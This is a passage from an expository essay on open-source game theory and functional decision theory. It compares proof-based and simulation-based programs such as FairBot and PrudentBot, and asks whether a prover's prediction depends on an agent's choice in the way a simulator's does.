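Since PA proves line 5, each program's search finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. The derivation uses only the rule that each program follows, so spacing, variable names and programming language make no difference. The two programs can even use different formal systems. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that uses PA plus the opposite axiom, since both systems contain every theorem of PA, including line 5.

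The derivation does not depend on cooperation being the better outcome. Oesterheld makes this point by replacing the two actions with arbitrary labels. A program that outputs label A if it can prove that its opponent outputs A will output A against itself, whatever A means. The programmer therefore has to choose the right statement for the program to try to prove, because a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise, will defect against its own copy.

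*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when a FairBot meets this mirror image of itself and both programs search for proofs up to the same length. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs turns each program into the other. It also turns any proof that one program takes an action into an equally long proof that the other takes the opposite action. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and its mirror image cooperates.

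Programs can also cooperate by trying to prove a weaker statement. In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell introduced a program that cooperates if it can prove "if this program cooperates, its opponent cooperates". Against an exact copy, the two halves are equivalent, so the proof is trivial and doesn't need Löb's theorem.

### PrudentBot: checking how the opponent treats DefectBot

FairBot gets $3 from CooperateBot when it could have had $4. It can't fix this just by drawing a different conclusion from the same information. Suppose some agent X relies only on what PA proves about how the opponent treats X, and suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot's search succeeds, and PA proves that FairBot cooperates with X. That is exactly what PA proves about CooperateBot, so X has to treat the two alike and must cooperate with CooperateBot as well. Barasz and colleagues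 proved this for every *modal agent* that considers only how its opponent treats it. (A modal agent chooses solely on the basis of what is provable about its opponent's behaviour, and ignores every other feature of the code.)

PrudentBot gets around this by also considering how its opponent treats a third program. It cooperates if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
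- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so it fails the second condition, and PrudentBot defects against it and gets $4.

The case where the opponent is FairBot shows why the second condition needs PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot unless PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA already proves that DefectBot defects, so if PA is consistent, there is no such proof and FairBot defects. But PA can't prove that FairBot defects, because it can't prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate. PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects because its extra axiom states that PA is consistent.

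PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies because it uses PA+1 for its second condition. If it used PA for both conditions, it would defect against them. PA can check the PA+1 proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PA proves that PrudentBot's second condition holds. The remaining condition is the same as FairBot's, so the five-line derivation applies again. The same argument works for two PrudentBots, since PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

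PrudentBot is also unexploitable if PA is sound, because its first condition requires a proof that the opponent cooperates. The following table gives the results for all pairs, with C for cooperate and D for defect. The row program's action comes first, and the last column gives the row program's total score over its four games.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
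| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D | $6 |
| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | $7 |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | $10 |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | $11 |

PrudentBot does best in this group, but no program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets $3 from it, while FairBot and PrudentBot get $1.

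Duclaux and colleagues studied a larger group of eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot and a FairBot with a limited search, but not PrudentBot. They simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation under one answer to an open question about proof lengths, and 95.9% did under the other. In most populations, FairBot survived alongside CooperateBot and a program that copies how its opponent treats CooperateBot. Defectors can invade a population of CooperateBots, but none of the eight programs earns more against FairBot than another FairBot does.

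### Is it a mistake to cooperate with CooperateBot?

Barasz and colleagues use a cold virus to illustrate why an agent need not cooperate with every CooperateBot. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect their friends. The virus could in theory mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it. Many things would count as CooperateBots under a loose enough description, so cooperating with all of them would be absurd.

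Oesterheld is less sure, because a player may have a reason to submit CooperateBot. The player could choose at random between CooperateBot and a second program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot. If the two are equally likely, a program that defects against both gets $4 against CooperateBot and $1 against the other, an average of $2.50, while a program that cooperates with both gets $3. (Cooperating with CooperateBot and defecting against the second program would earn even more, so the player would need a third program to check for that, and so on.) Filan replied that people in real tournaments often just write bad programs, and Oesterheld agreed that it makes sense to exploit those. Whether to defect against CooperateBot seems to depend on who wrote it and why.

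PrudentBot's test is also only a rough substitute for checking whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected, because the opponent's treatment of DefectBot doesn't settle that. Oesterheld and Filan considered a program that first searches for a proof of "if this program defects, its opponent cooperates", and defects if it finds one. This program would exploit CooperateBot directly. But to cooperate with its own copy, it might have to prove that the copy's first search fails, which faces the same obstacle that forced PrudentBot to use PA+1.

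### What each method runs and assumes

When two FairBots meet, each searches through possible proofs, without executing the other, until it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Two ε-grounded FairBots usually execute each other instead, and each simulated opponent usually executes a further copy of the first player. With ε = 0.05, a single game involves an average of 38 simulated runs across the two players.

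Duclaux and colleagues describe simulation and proof as two forms of the same thing, because a successful simulation is itself a computational proof of what the program does. That is true of trace proofs, but two FairBots couldn't cooperate using trace proofs alone. A trace of FairBot 2's run would include the steps in which it checks its proof about FairBot 1, so the trace would be longer than that proof. If both programs relied on traces, each proof would have to be longer than the other, which is impossible. At least one must therefore be a shortcut proof, which Löb's theorem provides.

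Simulation assumes much less about the opponent than proof does. It requires a source of random numbers and an opponent that halts, however obscure the opponent's code. Proof requires a sound formal system and an opponent simple enough to reason about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider this last requirement a serious practical drawback, since it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. The results of Gross and colleagues on very small networks support this concern.

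The proof searches are also far too slow to run, and Duclaux and colleagues note that even a length limit does not make them practical. They instead used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove what each pair of programs does. What people know about FairBot's behaviour therefore comes from proof-based prediction. The project took about two months and produced 159,000 lines, most of which AI agents wrote. In a related project, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, an automated system reproved 40 of 45 such results.

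Filan objected that simulation seems wasteful. Two FairBots need only one proof, whose length doesn't depend on any ε, while two ε-grounded FairBots keep simulating each other until one happens to stop. Oesterheld agreed, and suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern. Whatever the length of the chain, it ends in "cooperate" and every earlier call copies that answer, so the compiler could return "cooperate" without running any of them. But a program compiled this way is no longer really simulating its opponent, because a short argument about how the run must end has replaced the run itself.

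### The two kinds of FairBot cooperate with each other

Programs meant to be robust should cope with opponents that use a different method. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate. Let G be the sentence "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot" and F the sentence "FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot".

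1. □G → F, because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent does.
2. F → G, because the ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates immediately or runs FairBot and copies it.
3. □G → G, from lines 1 and 2.
4. G, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot therefore finds its proof and cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates whether or not it runs FairBot first. The random choice causes little difficulty for PA because Oesterheld treats the random bits as part of the program's input. The proof only has to cover the bits that make the program stop and the bits that make it run its opponent.

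PrudentBot needs a small change because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, a threshold the programmer chooses. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. With ε = 0.05, a threshold of 0.95 works, but a threshold of 0.99 makes PrudentBot defect, and the ε-grounded FairBot then defects 95% of the time.

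With a suitable threshold and ε no higher than 2/3, any two of these programs cooperate and form an equilibrium. Under the same conditions, either of them also does so with FairBot or with the program that searches for a proof of "if this program cooperates, its opponent cooperates". CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. This is good evidence that the newer programs respond to something more general than a shared design, although all of them were built for the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation has an obvious meaning.

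### What simulation can achieve with more players

With three players, the ε-grounded FairBot may never finish running, because simulations can multiply faster than its random stops end them. Each program has two opponents to simulate, so each call starts an average of 2(1 − ε) new simulations. With ε = 0.05 that average is 1.9, and the tenth level has about 613 simulations on average.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. In their first version, all players see the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program looks for the first number below ε. If that number comes first in the sequence, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the players, including itself, on copies of the sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front. The simulated programs find the same number below ε, but closer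 to the start. Every branch stops at that number, so the simulations can't go on forever.

The number of simulations can still be enormous. For small ε the average running time is infinite, even though the programs halt with probability 1. But most of the simulations are duplicates, and a program that stores and reuses each result has a finite average running time. It also gets something like the full history of a repeated game, whereas the original ε-grounded FairBot could respond only to its opponent's last move.

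With shared random numbers, these programs can support every bargain in Tennenholtz's folk theorem except those that leave some player with no more than they could secure under punishment. The programs can also support some additional bargains in which the players coordinate their random choices.

Without shared random numbers, programs cannot reach some bargains. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates each get 10 gold pieces if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout its opponents' simulations. Each of the other programs runs its own simulation with its own random numbers, so one may detect a defection while the other does not. As a result,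 they often fail to hire the lawyer together, and the defecting pirate averages more than 10 pieces whatever punishment the others choose.

The problem disappears in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions, because the players then don't need to coordinate punishments. For games in general, Cooper and colleagues proved that no simulation-based program can achieve the whole folk theorem without shared random numbers. Exactly which bargains are possible is still unknown. Nobody has published a full folk theorem for proof-based programs. Oesterheld told Filan he was fairly sure one holds when the players share random numbers, probably for programs that combine proof with a random stop.

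## What a proof-based prediction depends on

Comparing two ideal predictors is the easiest way to see whether a prediction by proof depends on the agent's output in the same way as a prediction by simulation. The *simulator* runs the agent's program to the end. The *prover* searches for a PA proof of the agent's output and, given unlimited time, always finds one if the agent halts. Assuming that PA is sound, both predictors are always right, so their track records can't distinguish them.

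To test what a proof-based prediction depends on, one can edit the agent's code so that its output changes, replace the code with different code that has the same output, or leave the code unchanged and ask what the predictor would have done if the output had been different.

### Editing the code

The agent that adds up the first million odd numbers one-boxes if the total is a perfect square. Changing one character could make it start from 2 instead of 1, so that it adds up even numbers. The total after k additions is then k(k + 1), which lies strictly between k² and (k + 1)², so it can't be a square and the agent two-boxes. The simulator and the prover both change their prediction from one-boxing to two-boxing, the simulator by doing a million additions and the prover by this argument.

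The same is true of any other edit that flips the output, because both predictors are right about every program that halts. They compute the same function from programs to predictions, so changing only the agent's code can't distinguish them. A predictor that knows only the programmer's nationality would make the same prediction before and after such an edit.

The forum post *dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* turns this test into a definition, in which a prediction depends on an agent, in the sense FDT needs, to the extent that it relies on correlations that would hold whatever source code was chosen for the agent. By this definition, the prover's prediction depends on the agent exactly as much as the simulator's does. One commenter liked the definition but noted that FDT is also meant for people, who have no control over their source code.

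However, the test is too easy to pass. Suppose a predictor keeps a copy of the original code and predicts "one box" if the agent's code matches the copy and "two boxes" otherwise. Changing the 1 to a 2 flips this prediction too, but so does adding a blank line, which doesn't affect the agent's choice.

### Replacing the code with an equivalent program

The second test replaces the agent with a different program that also outputs "one box". The new program might multiply 1,000,000 by itself and check whether the result is a square, or it might just print "one box". The simulator then executes different steps and the prover finds a different proof, but both still predict "one box". The predictor with the stored copy switches to "two boxes", which is wrong.

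| Predictor | After an edit that flips the output | After a switch to an equivalent program |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Prediction flips | No change |
| Prover | Prediction flips | No change |
| Compares the code with a stored copy | Prediction flips | Prediction flips |
| Knows only the programmer's nationality | No change | No change |

Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds only to the choice it expects, however the agent arrives at that choice. A commenter on *dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* describes an unfair predictor called Alpha, which reads the agent's source code and rewards only agents that pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It punishes agents that make the same choice by a different computation. A predictor that simulates the agent and one that proves what the agent will choose are both fair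 by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because they respond only to the predicted choice.

Modal agents are programs whose choices depend only on what is provable about their opponents' behaviour. Barasz and colleagues call two agents *behaviourally equivalent* if, for every opponent, PA proves that both take the same action against it. They proved that a modal agent takes the same action against behaviourally equivalent opponents.

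A modal agent treats behaviourally equivalent opponents Y and Z the same way. For example, FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA proves "Y cooperates with FairBot if and only if Z does", any proof that Y cooperates can be extended to a proof that Z cooperates, and vice versa. PA therefore proves that both cooperate or proves neither, so FairBot treats them the same way. Other modal agents combine several conditions using "and", "or", "not" and nested boxes, and some conditions concern how the opponent treats a third program such as DefectBot. Behavioural equivalence covers every opponent, so each condition, and any combination of conditions, is true of Y exactly when it is true of Z.

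The theorem carries over to Newcomb's problem because a predictor that fills the box if and only if it is provable that the agent one-boxes follows the same kind of rule as FairBot. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent because it compares source code and so treats equivalent programs differently.

Barasz and colleagues also describe JustBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. JustBot's code differs from FairBot's because it refers to another program, but the two have the same condition for cooperating. No modal agent can treat them differently, but a program that compares text can cooperate with FairBot's exact code and defect against everything else. JustBot would cooperate with this program, which would defect against it.

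The theorem requires that PA can *prove* the equivalence, not just that the equivalence is true. Consider an idealised program that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, this program always defects, like DefectBot, but PA can't prove this. Now take a modal agent that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent defects against it. This agent cooperates with DefectBot and defects against the other program, although the two never act differently. The problem doesn't arise for agents that halt. If two agents both halt and return "one box", PA has a trace proof for each, and so proves that their outputs are the same.

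### Supposing a different output from the same code

An FDT agent has to ask what the predictor would have done if the agent's code, unchanged, had returned "two boxes", and neither test covers that question. Editing the code would come too late, because the predictor has already read it by the time the agent chooses. A commenter on *dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* rejects the post's definition for a similar reason, arguing that such an agent has a fixed algorithm and chooses only what that algorithm outputs.

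A deterministic program couldn't have returned a different output, so when the agent asks what would happen if it did, its question is a *counterpossible*, a conditional whose "if" part is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant of FDT that seems to avoid counterpossibles, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. But the predictor based its prediction on the function the agent actually has. To make the prediction match the choice, the agent would have to imagine that predictors of its actual function treated that function as if it behaved like the new one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

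In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains the problem with supposing that an agent's function returned something it could not have returned. When mathematicians suppose something impossible, as in a proof by contradiction, they accept whatever follows, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. Supposing that the function returned "two boxes" would therefore imply both that the opaque box was empty and that it contained $1,000,000. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill adds that when he tries to imagine the closest world in which a sum comes out differently, its laws of nature are so different that it has no atoms or electrons.

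Suppose the odd-number agent had two-boxed with its code unchanged. Some fact of arithmetic would have to be different, perhaps the result of one of the additions or whether 10^12 is a square. If it were also different in the simulator's run, the simulator would have predicted "two boxes". If arithmetic still worked normally in that run, the simulator would have wrongly predicted "one box". Similarly, either the prover's argument by induction would have failed, leaving a proof of "two boxes" to be found, or it would have worked as usual.

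If the agent two-boxes and the predictor is always right, then the prediction is "two boxes". This argument works for both the simulator and the prover. The only difference is that the simulator is always right because it runs the same code, and the prover because PA is sound. The simulator's run matches the agent's step for step, so an imagined error at the agent's 700,000th addition has an obvious counterpart in the simulator, whereas a shortcut proof has no 700,000th addition. This doesn't give the simulator an advantage, because the supposition concerns only the agent's output and leaves open where the error occurs.

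This difference matters to anyone who reasons strictly within PA. PA can prove that the simulator's prediction matches the agent's output without computing the output, because both come from running the same code. It can't do the same for the prover because, by Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves that the agent one-boxes, then the agent one-boxes" only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. So when an agent two-boxes, PA (if consistent) can't rule out that the prover predicts "one box". PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, can rule this out, because a consistent PA never proves the wrong output for an agent that halts. Linking the prover's prediction to the output therefore takes one more assumption than linking the simulator's, though nearly every mathematician accepts it.

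### Computing a function or representing it

By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, the behaviour of two physical systems "subjunctively depends" on a function if both systems compute it. The systems need not have a common cause. Humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe could build calculators independently, and the displays would still match.

In the formal version of FDT, the agent starts with a graph whose arrows represent all such dependencies, much as a CDT agent starts with a graph of causes and effects. One point on the graph stands for the output of the agent's own function. The agent sets this point to "one box", follows the arrows to see what changes, does the same for "two boxes", and picks the better result. The graph is an input to the theory, so whoever draws it has to decide beforehand whether the prediction depends on the agent's output. Yudkowsky and Soares call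 finding a way to derive such graphs "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT.

Their definition is of limited help with the prover because it doesn't clearly cover even the predictor they had in mind. They write that Newcomb's predictor does not literally implement the agent's decision function but contains an accurate mental representation of it. If dependence requires two systems to compute the same function, a predictor that only represents the function doesn't qualify.

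The narrowest reading requires the two systems to go through the same calculation. Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, describes subjunctive dependence as two decision processes involving the same calculation. A simulator meets this requirement, and a trace proof probably does too. A shortcut proof about the odd-number agent does not, because it leaves out nearly all of the agent's additions. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also leans towards this reading. In its main example, Death predicts which city a person will flee to by running "a copy or near copy" of that person's procedure, and Levinstein and Soares generalise that good predictors use the same decision procedure as the agent or a similar one. The prover is a counterexample, because it is never wrong even though searching for proofs is nothing like adding odd numbers. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that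 FDT needs a theory of when two different algorithms are similar enough, and that no full theory exists.

In mathematics, though, a function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, regardless of how the outputs are calculated. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have this in mind when they say that two calculators of different design give equivalent answers. A prover that can derive what the agent would do in any situation then computes the agent's function by another method. But if only one situation counts, a broken predictor that always answers "one box" also computes the function of every agent that one-boxes in that situation. Excluding the broken predictor requires checking what it would predict in other situations or for other programs, and checking other programs is the first test again.

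Yudkowsky and Soares also write that the predictor builds a representation of the agent and bases the prediction on the representation's properties. The prover fits this description well, because source code represents a program perfectly and returning "one box" is a property one can prove from it. The prover fits less well with their remark that the agent in effect has a "twin" inside the predictor's mind, since a shortcut proof doesn't reproduce the agent's weighing of the options.

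Another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples suggests that dependence doesn't require a twin. A scribe watches a calculator in Paris and writes down whatever it displays. What she writes depends subjunctively on the calculator's output, because if the output were different she would write something different. The scribe does no arithmetic and may not know how. If what she writes still depends on the calculator, it is hard to see why a prover's prediction shouldn't depend on an agent whose program the prover never runs. The calculator's output does cause what the scribe writes, whereas the agent's choice can't cause the prediction, because the prover finishes before the agent chooses. But Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as only one kind of subjunctive dependence, and their distant calculators have no causal connection either. The broad reading, on which the prover's prediction depends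 on the agent, fits their examples better than the wording of their definition does.

### Is there a fact about which algorithm a predictor runs?

MacAskill doubts that physical systems run one algorithm rather than another in any objective sense. His example is a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one wouldn't, so for 6288 + 1048 it displays −7336. It may compute the sum and then take the negative, or people in that country may write positive numbers with a minus sign, in which case it computes the same thing as an ordinary calculator. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves settles which interpretation is right. Whether a simulator runs the agent's algorithm would then depend on how someone chooses to interpret its symbols, and FDT would recommend one-boxing under one interpretation and two-boxing under another.

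He also points out that on most accounts of physical computation, a single system runs many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy had the same structure as the agent's algorithm, an FDT agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

If MacAskill is right, his argument is a bigger problem for simulation than for proof. The main reason to think that a simulator's prediction depends on the agent in a way that a prover's doesn't is that the simulator runs the agent's algorithm, and that reason fails if there is no fact about which algorithm the simulator runs. The first two tests still work, because they depend only on whether changing the code changes what the predictor puts in the box, which anyone can check by opening it.

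MacAskill's other objection concerns borderline cases. Suppose a physical process makes people one-box and also, by a separate route, puts money in their boxes. FDT treats this as a mere statistical regularity and recommends two-boxing. Now suppose the process leads to the money through an intermediary, who sees that it will make an agent one-box and so fills the agent's box. This looks like a prediction, so FDT presumably recommends one-boxing. In a series of cases between these two, the intermediary understands less and less of what they are doing. FDT's recommendation has to switch somewhere in the series, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could affect what it is rational to do.

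Predictions about programs form a similar series, from simulation through trace proofs and ever shorter proofs to rules of thumb such as "programs written in this style usually one-box". If a prediction depends on the agent only when it goes through the agent's computation, the line between dependent and independent predictions has to fall somewhere among the proofs, and there is no natural place to draw it.

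There is a natural dividing line between the shortest proofs and rules of thumb. A proof's premises about the code guarantee the output, so any edit that flips the output must make at least one premise false. For example, the agent that forces its estimate of the predictor's accuracy into the range from 90% to 100% one-boxes if the estimate is above 50.05%. A rule of thumb might predict one-boxing from the line that forces the estimate into that range. If someone changed "above" to "below" in the final comparison, the agent would two-box, but the rule of thumb would still predict one-boxing. A proof that the agent one-boxes has to use the final comparison too, so the edit would make one of its premises false.

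This reply works only for predictors that have a proof. Yudkowsky and Soares also want FDT to cover imperfect predictors, and say that errors in a predictor's model weaken the dependence without removing it. MacAskill's question about where to draw the line remains open for a predictor that uses a rough model and is right 99% of the time.

Abram Demski, a researcher who works on related theories, replied in the comments to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT is vague partly by design, since the name was meant to cover a family of theories. He also thinks other decision theories face similar indeterminacy. EDT, for instance, has serious trouble when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. An agent that has proved it will one-box gives two-boxing a probability of zero, so the expected payoff conditional on two-boxing is undefined.

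### Does FDT need an exact simulation?

A more radical objection is that FDT makes no recommendation at all. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued that nobody understands the counterpossibles FDT relies on and that they can never be well defined. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) responds with a defence of FDT, but it leaves this argument for others to answer and concentrates on whether FDT's recommendations are sensible.

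This objection separates proof from simulation more sharply than either of MacAskill's does. If the agent's function had returned "two boxes", a predictor running exactly the same function would presumably have returned "two boxes" too. If the predictor runs a different function, its output is a second mathematical fact, and there may be no answer to whether that fact would have been different if the first had been. A prover runs a different function, and so does any predictor that uses a simplified model of the agent, as nearly all realistic predictors do. If there is no answer in these cases, FDT would make a recommendation only in the rare case of an exact simulation.

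A defender of FDT could replace counterpossibles with ordinary conditional probabilities and ask what prediction the agent would expect if it learned its own output. This gives a clear answer when the predictor is a prover. But it also gives one when the predictor goes by the programmer's nationality, because learning that it one-boxes gives the agent evidence about where its programmer comes from. FDT would then recommend one-boxing in that case too, making it a form of EDT.

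The objection is right that FDT lacks a rule here, but exact simulation seems to need the same rule. Under the impossible supposition, two runs of the same function must give the same output only if the logical connection between them still holds. "A sound prover proves only what is true" is also a logical connection, and nobody has explained why the first should survive the supposition and the second should not.

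### Avoiding the impossible supposition

Schwarz asks why FDT needs an impossible supposition when the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who two-boxes here". Such agents are possible, so this is an ordinary supposition about how things might have been.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Alexander Kocurek similarly argues that "the agent's algorithm" is ambiguous in the way that "the president" is. It can mean the particular function the agent actually uses, which couldn't have had a different output, or whatever function the agent happens to use, which could have been a different one with a different output. Kocurek argues that the second meaning is enough to get the results FDT's supporters want, including one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. It also suits humans, who don't know which algorithm they follow.

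Under the second meaning, the third test becomes the first. The agent asks what the predictor would have done with a different program, and the answer is the same whether the predictor uses simulation or proof.

This solution works least well for agents that are programs. Kocurek describes an assumption, Counterfactual Robustness, that the agent is certain it would still have the same algorithm even if that algorithm's output were different. People rarely have grounds for such certainty, but a program that can read its own source code might. For that program the two meanings are the same, so the supposition is again impossible.

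Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable even then, and lists three kinds of theory meant to explain counterpossibles. The first ranks impossible worlds by how similar they are to the actual one. The second extends causal graphs to include mathematical facts. The third, which Kocurek has helped develop, treats an impossible supposition as a change in what the words mean. To suppose that 10^12 isn't a square, for example, one considers ways of using the word "square" that would exclude it. Kocurek admits this theory is incomplete, because it doesn't specify which changes of meaning are reasonable.

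Schwarz also worried that supposing something impossible would break the rules of probability. An agent that is certain of PA's axioms should be certain of everything that follows from them, including "this program returns 'one box'", yet FDT requires it to suppose the opposite. Kocurek answers by separating the agent's use of words like "not" from that of the theorist describing the agent. The agent can then entertain a sentence that contradicts itself in the agent's own terms, while the theorist still uses consistent probabilities. This answer applies equally to both predictors because the difficulty comes from the supposition about the agent's output.

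The second kind of theory, which is closest to FDT's own graphs, provides the best argument for treating proof and simulation differently. When an agent changes a point on a graph, the effects follow only the arrows leading out of that point, and everything that feeds into it stays the same. For a simulator, FDT uses a single point for the function's output, with one arrow to the agent's choice and another to the prediction, so changing the point changes both. For the prover, the arrows could be drawn in two ways. One option is an arrow from the output to the prediction, because PA proves "the program returns 'one box'" only if it does. However, a good explanation of why the odd-number agent one-boxes is that the sum of the first k odd numbers is always k², and the prover uses the same fact. The graph could therefore have arrows from this general fact to both the output and the prediction.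 Changing the output would then leave the prediction as it was, and an FDT agent would two-box against a predictor that is never wrong.

This second graph treats the general fact much as FDT treats nationality, as something behind both the choice and the prediction. But a Scot can two-box, whereas the program can't return "two boxes" if the general fact holds and the rest of its code stays the same. Holding the general fact fixed while changing the output therefore means imagining a contradiction exactly where the agent is trying to compare its options. That is a reason to prefer the first graph, but not a decisive one, since every counterpossible involves a contradiction somewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares say it isn't clear whether graphs of this type can represent logical dependence satisfactorily.

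Schwarz raises a related question: if FDT had given a different output in one problem, would its outputs in other problems have stayed the same? This is especially hard to answer for shortcut proofs, because a proof often relies on a fact that covers many situations, such as "this agent one-boxes whatever its estimate of the predictor's accuracy". Supposing a different output in one situation makes that general fact false, and it is unclear what the prover would then have predicted about the others. The question also arises for a simulator, but it is easier to set aside there because the simulator runs the agent separately for each situation.

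### An equivalence the agent can check

The pragmatic version of FDT doesn't use a theory of counterpossibles. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. It then looks for parts of the world that behave like its own decision process, even if their inputs and outputs are labelled differently. A match counts only if the agent can specify it, check it and gain from it. If the agent expects to do better by acting on a match than by following CDT's recommendation, it acts on the match. Otherwise, it follows CDT.

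This approach handles the foreign calculator. Its outputs match an ordinary calculator's once one adds or removes the minus signs, and nobody has to decide which algorithm it is "really" running. An accidental match between the agent and the US economy wouldn't count, because no agent could identify and benefit from it.

An agent can check for a match as programmers check whether two programs do the same job, by comparing the code, proving that the two always agree, or trying many inputs to find a disagreement. Two sorting programs can pass such checks even if they work in completely different ways. The simulator passes almost trivially. To check the prover, the agent could submit thousands of programs and compare the predictions with the programs' actual outputs, or study the proof search and confirm that it accepts only valid proofs. The predictor that goes by nationality fails any such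 check.

This relies on the first two tests and drops the third, so it treats the simulator and the prover the same. The drawback is that the recommendation depends on what the agent can check. An agent that reasons strictly within PA can confirm that a simulator matches it but, because of Löb's theorem, can't confirm in general that the prover does. A less capable agent might not understand proof searches at all. If such agents required certainty, they would one-box against the simulator and two-box against the prover, although both predictors are always right.

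The pragmatic version doesn't require certainty, however, because the agent weighs each match by how likely it is to be real. Let p be the probability that the prediction follows the agent's output, and suppose that otherwise the contents of the box are fixed whatever the agent does. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the prediction follows the output and costs $1,000 in either case, so on average it gains 1,000,000p − 1,000 dollars. That is positive whenever p is above 0.1%, and an agent with even modest confidence in the prover's proofs will put p far above that. The recommendation still changes abruptly at the threshold, as MacAskill complained, but the two options are worth the same there, so an agent slightly on the wrong side loses almost nothing.

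## Limited proof searches and agents that reason about them

An outsider can find out what a prediction depends on by editing the agent's code and watching the predictor, but the agent has to work it out by reasoning. If it reasons by proof, its choice depends on which statements about the prediction it can prove. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if PA proves that the agent A one-boxes, with no limit on proof length. Suppose also that A is an ordinary program that always halts with one of the two choices. To compare its options, A needs to know whether the box is full if it one-boxes and whether the box is empty if it two-boxes.

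### What an agent can prove about its payoff

PA proves "if A one-boxes, the box is full" for every such agent. Any run of A that ends in "one box" can be turned into a trace proof. PA can describe this procedure and prove that it always works, so PA proves "if A one-boxes, then □(A one-boxes)". (This is an instance of provable Σ₁-completeness. A Σ₁ sentence claims that some number passes a mechanical check, as "A one-boxes" does.) The predictor fills the box whenever □(A one-boxes) holds, so PA proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000.

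"If A two-boxes, the box is empty" is harder to prove, because the box is empty only if PA has no proof that A one-boxes. PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent, proves it, since a consistent PA never proves the wrong output for a program that halts.

If an agent A two-boxes, PA alone can't prove the conditional "if A two-boxes, the box is empty". PA has a trace proof that A two-boxes, so if it also proved the conditional, it would prove that the box is empty, and therefore that a certain sentence has no proof in PA. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so this would amount to proving PA's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. If A one-boxes, PA does prove the conditional, but only because it proves that A doesn't two-box. In ordinary logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so PA also proves "if A two-boxes, the box holds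 a trillion dollars".

The asymmetry arises because an empty box requires that no proof exists, and PA can't prove that about any sentence. A full box only requires a proof to exist, and a run of A supplies one. A simulating predictor avoids the problem because both conditionals follow from its code.

The asymmetry reverses if the predictor fills the box *unless* PA proves that A two-boxes. This predictor makes the same predictions about every agent that halts, but it needs a proof to leave the box empty, not to fill it. The table gives the system needed to prove each conditional for every halting agent.

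| The predictor fills the box if | "If A one-boxes, the box is full" | "If A two-boxes, the box is empty" |
|---|---|---|
| running A gives "one box" | PA | PA |
| PA proves that A one-boxes | PA | PA+1 |
| PA doesn't prove that A two-boxes | PA+1 | PA |

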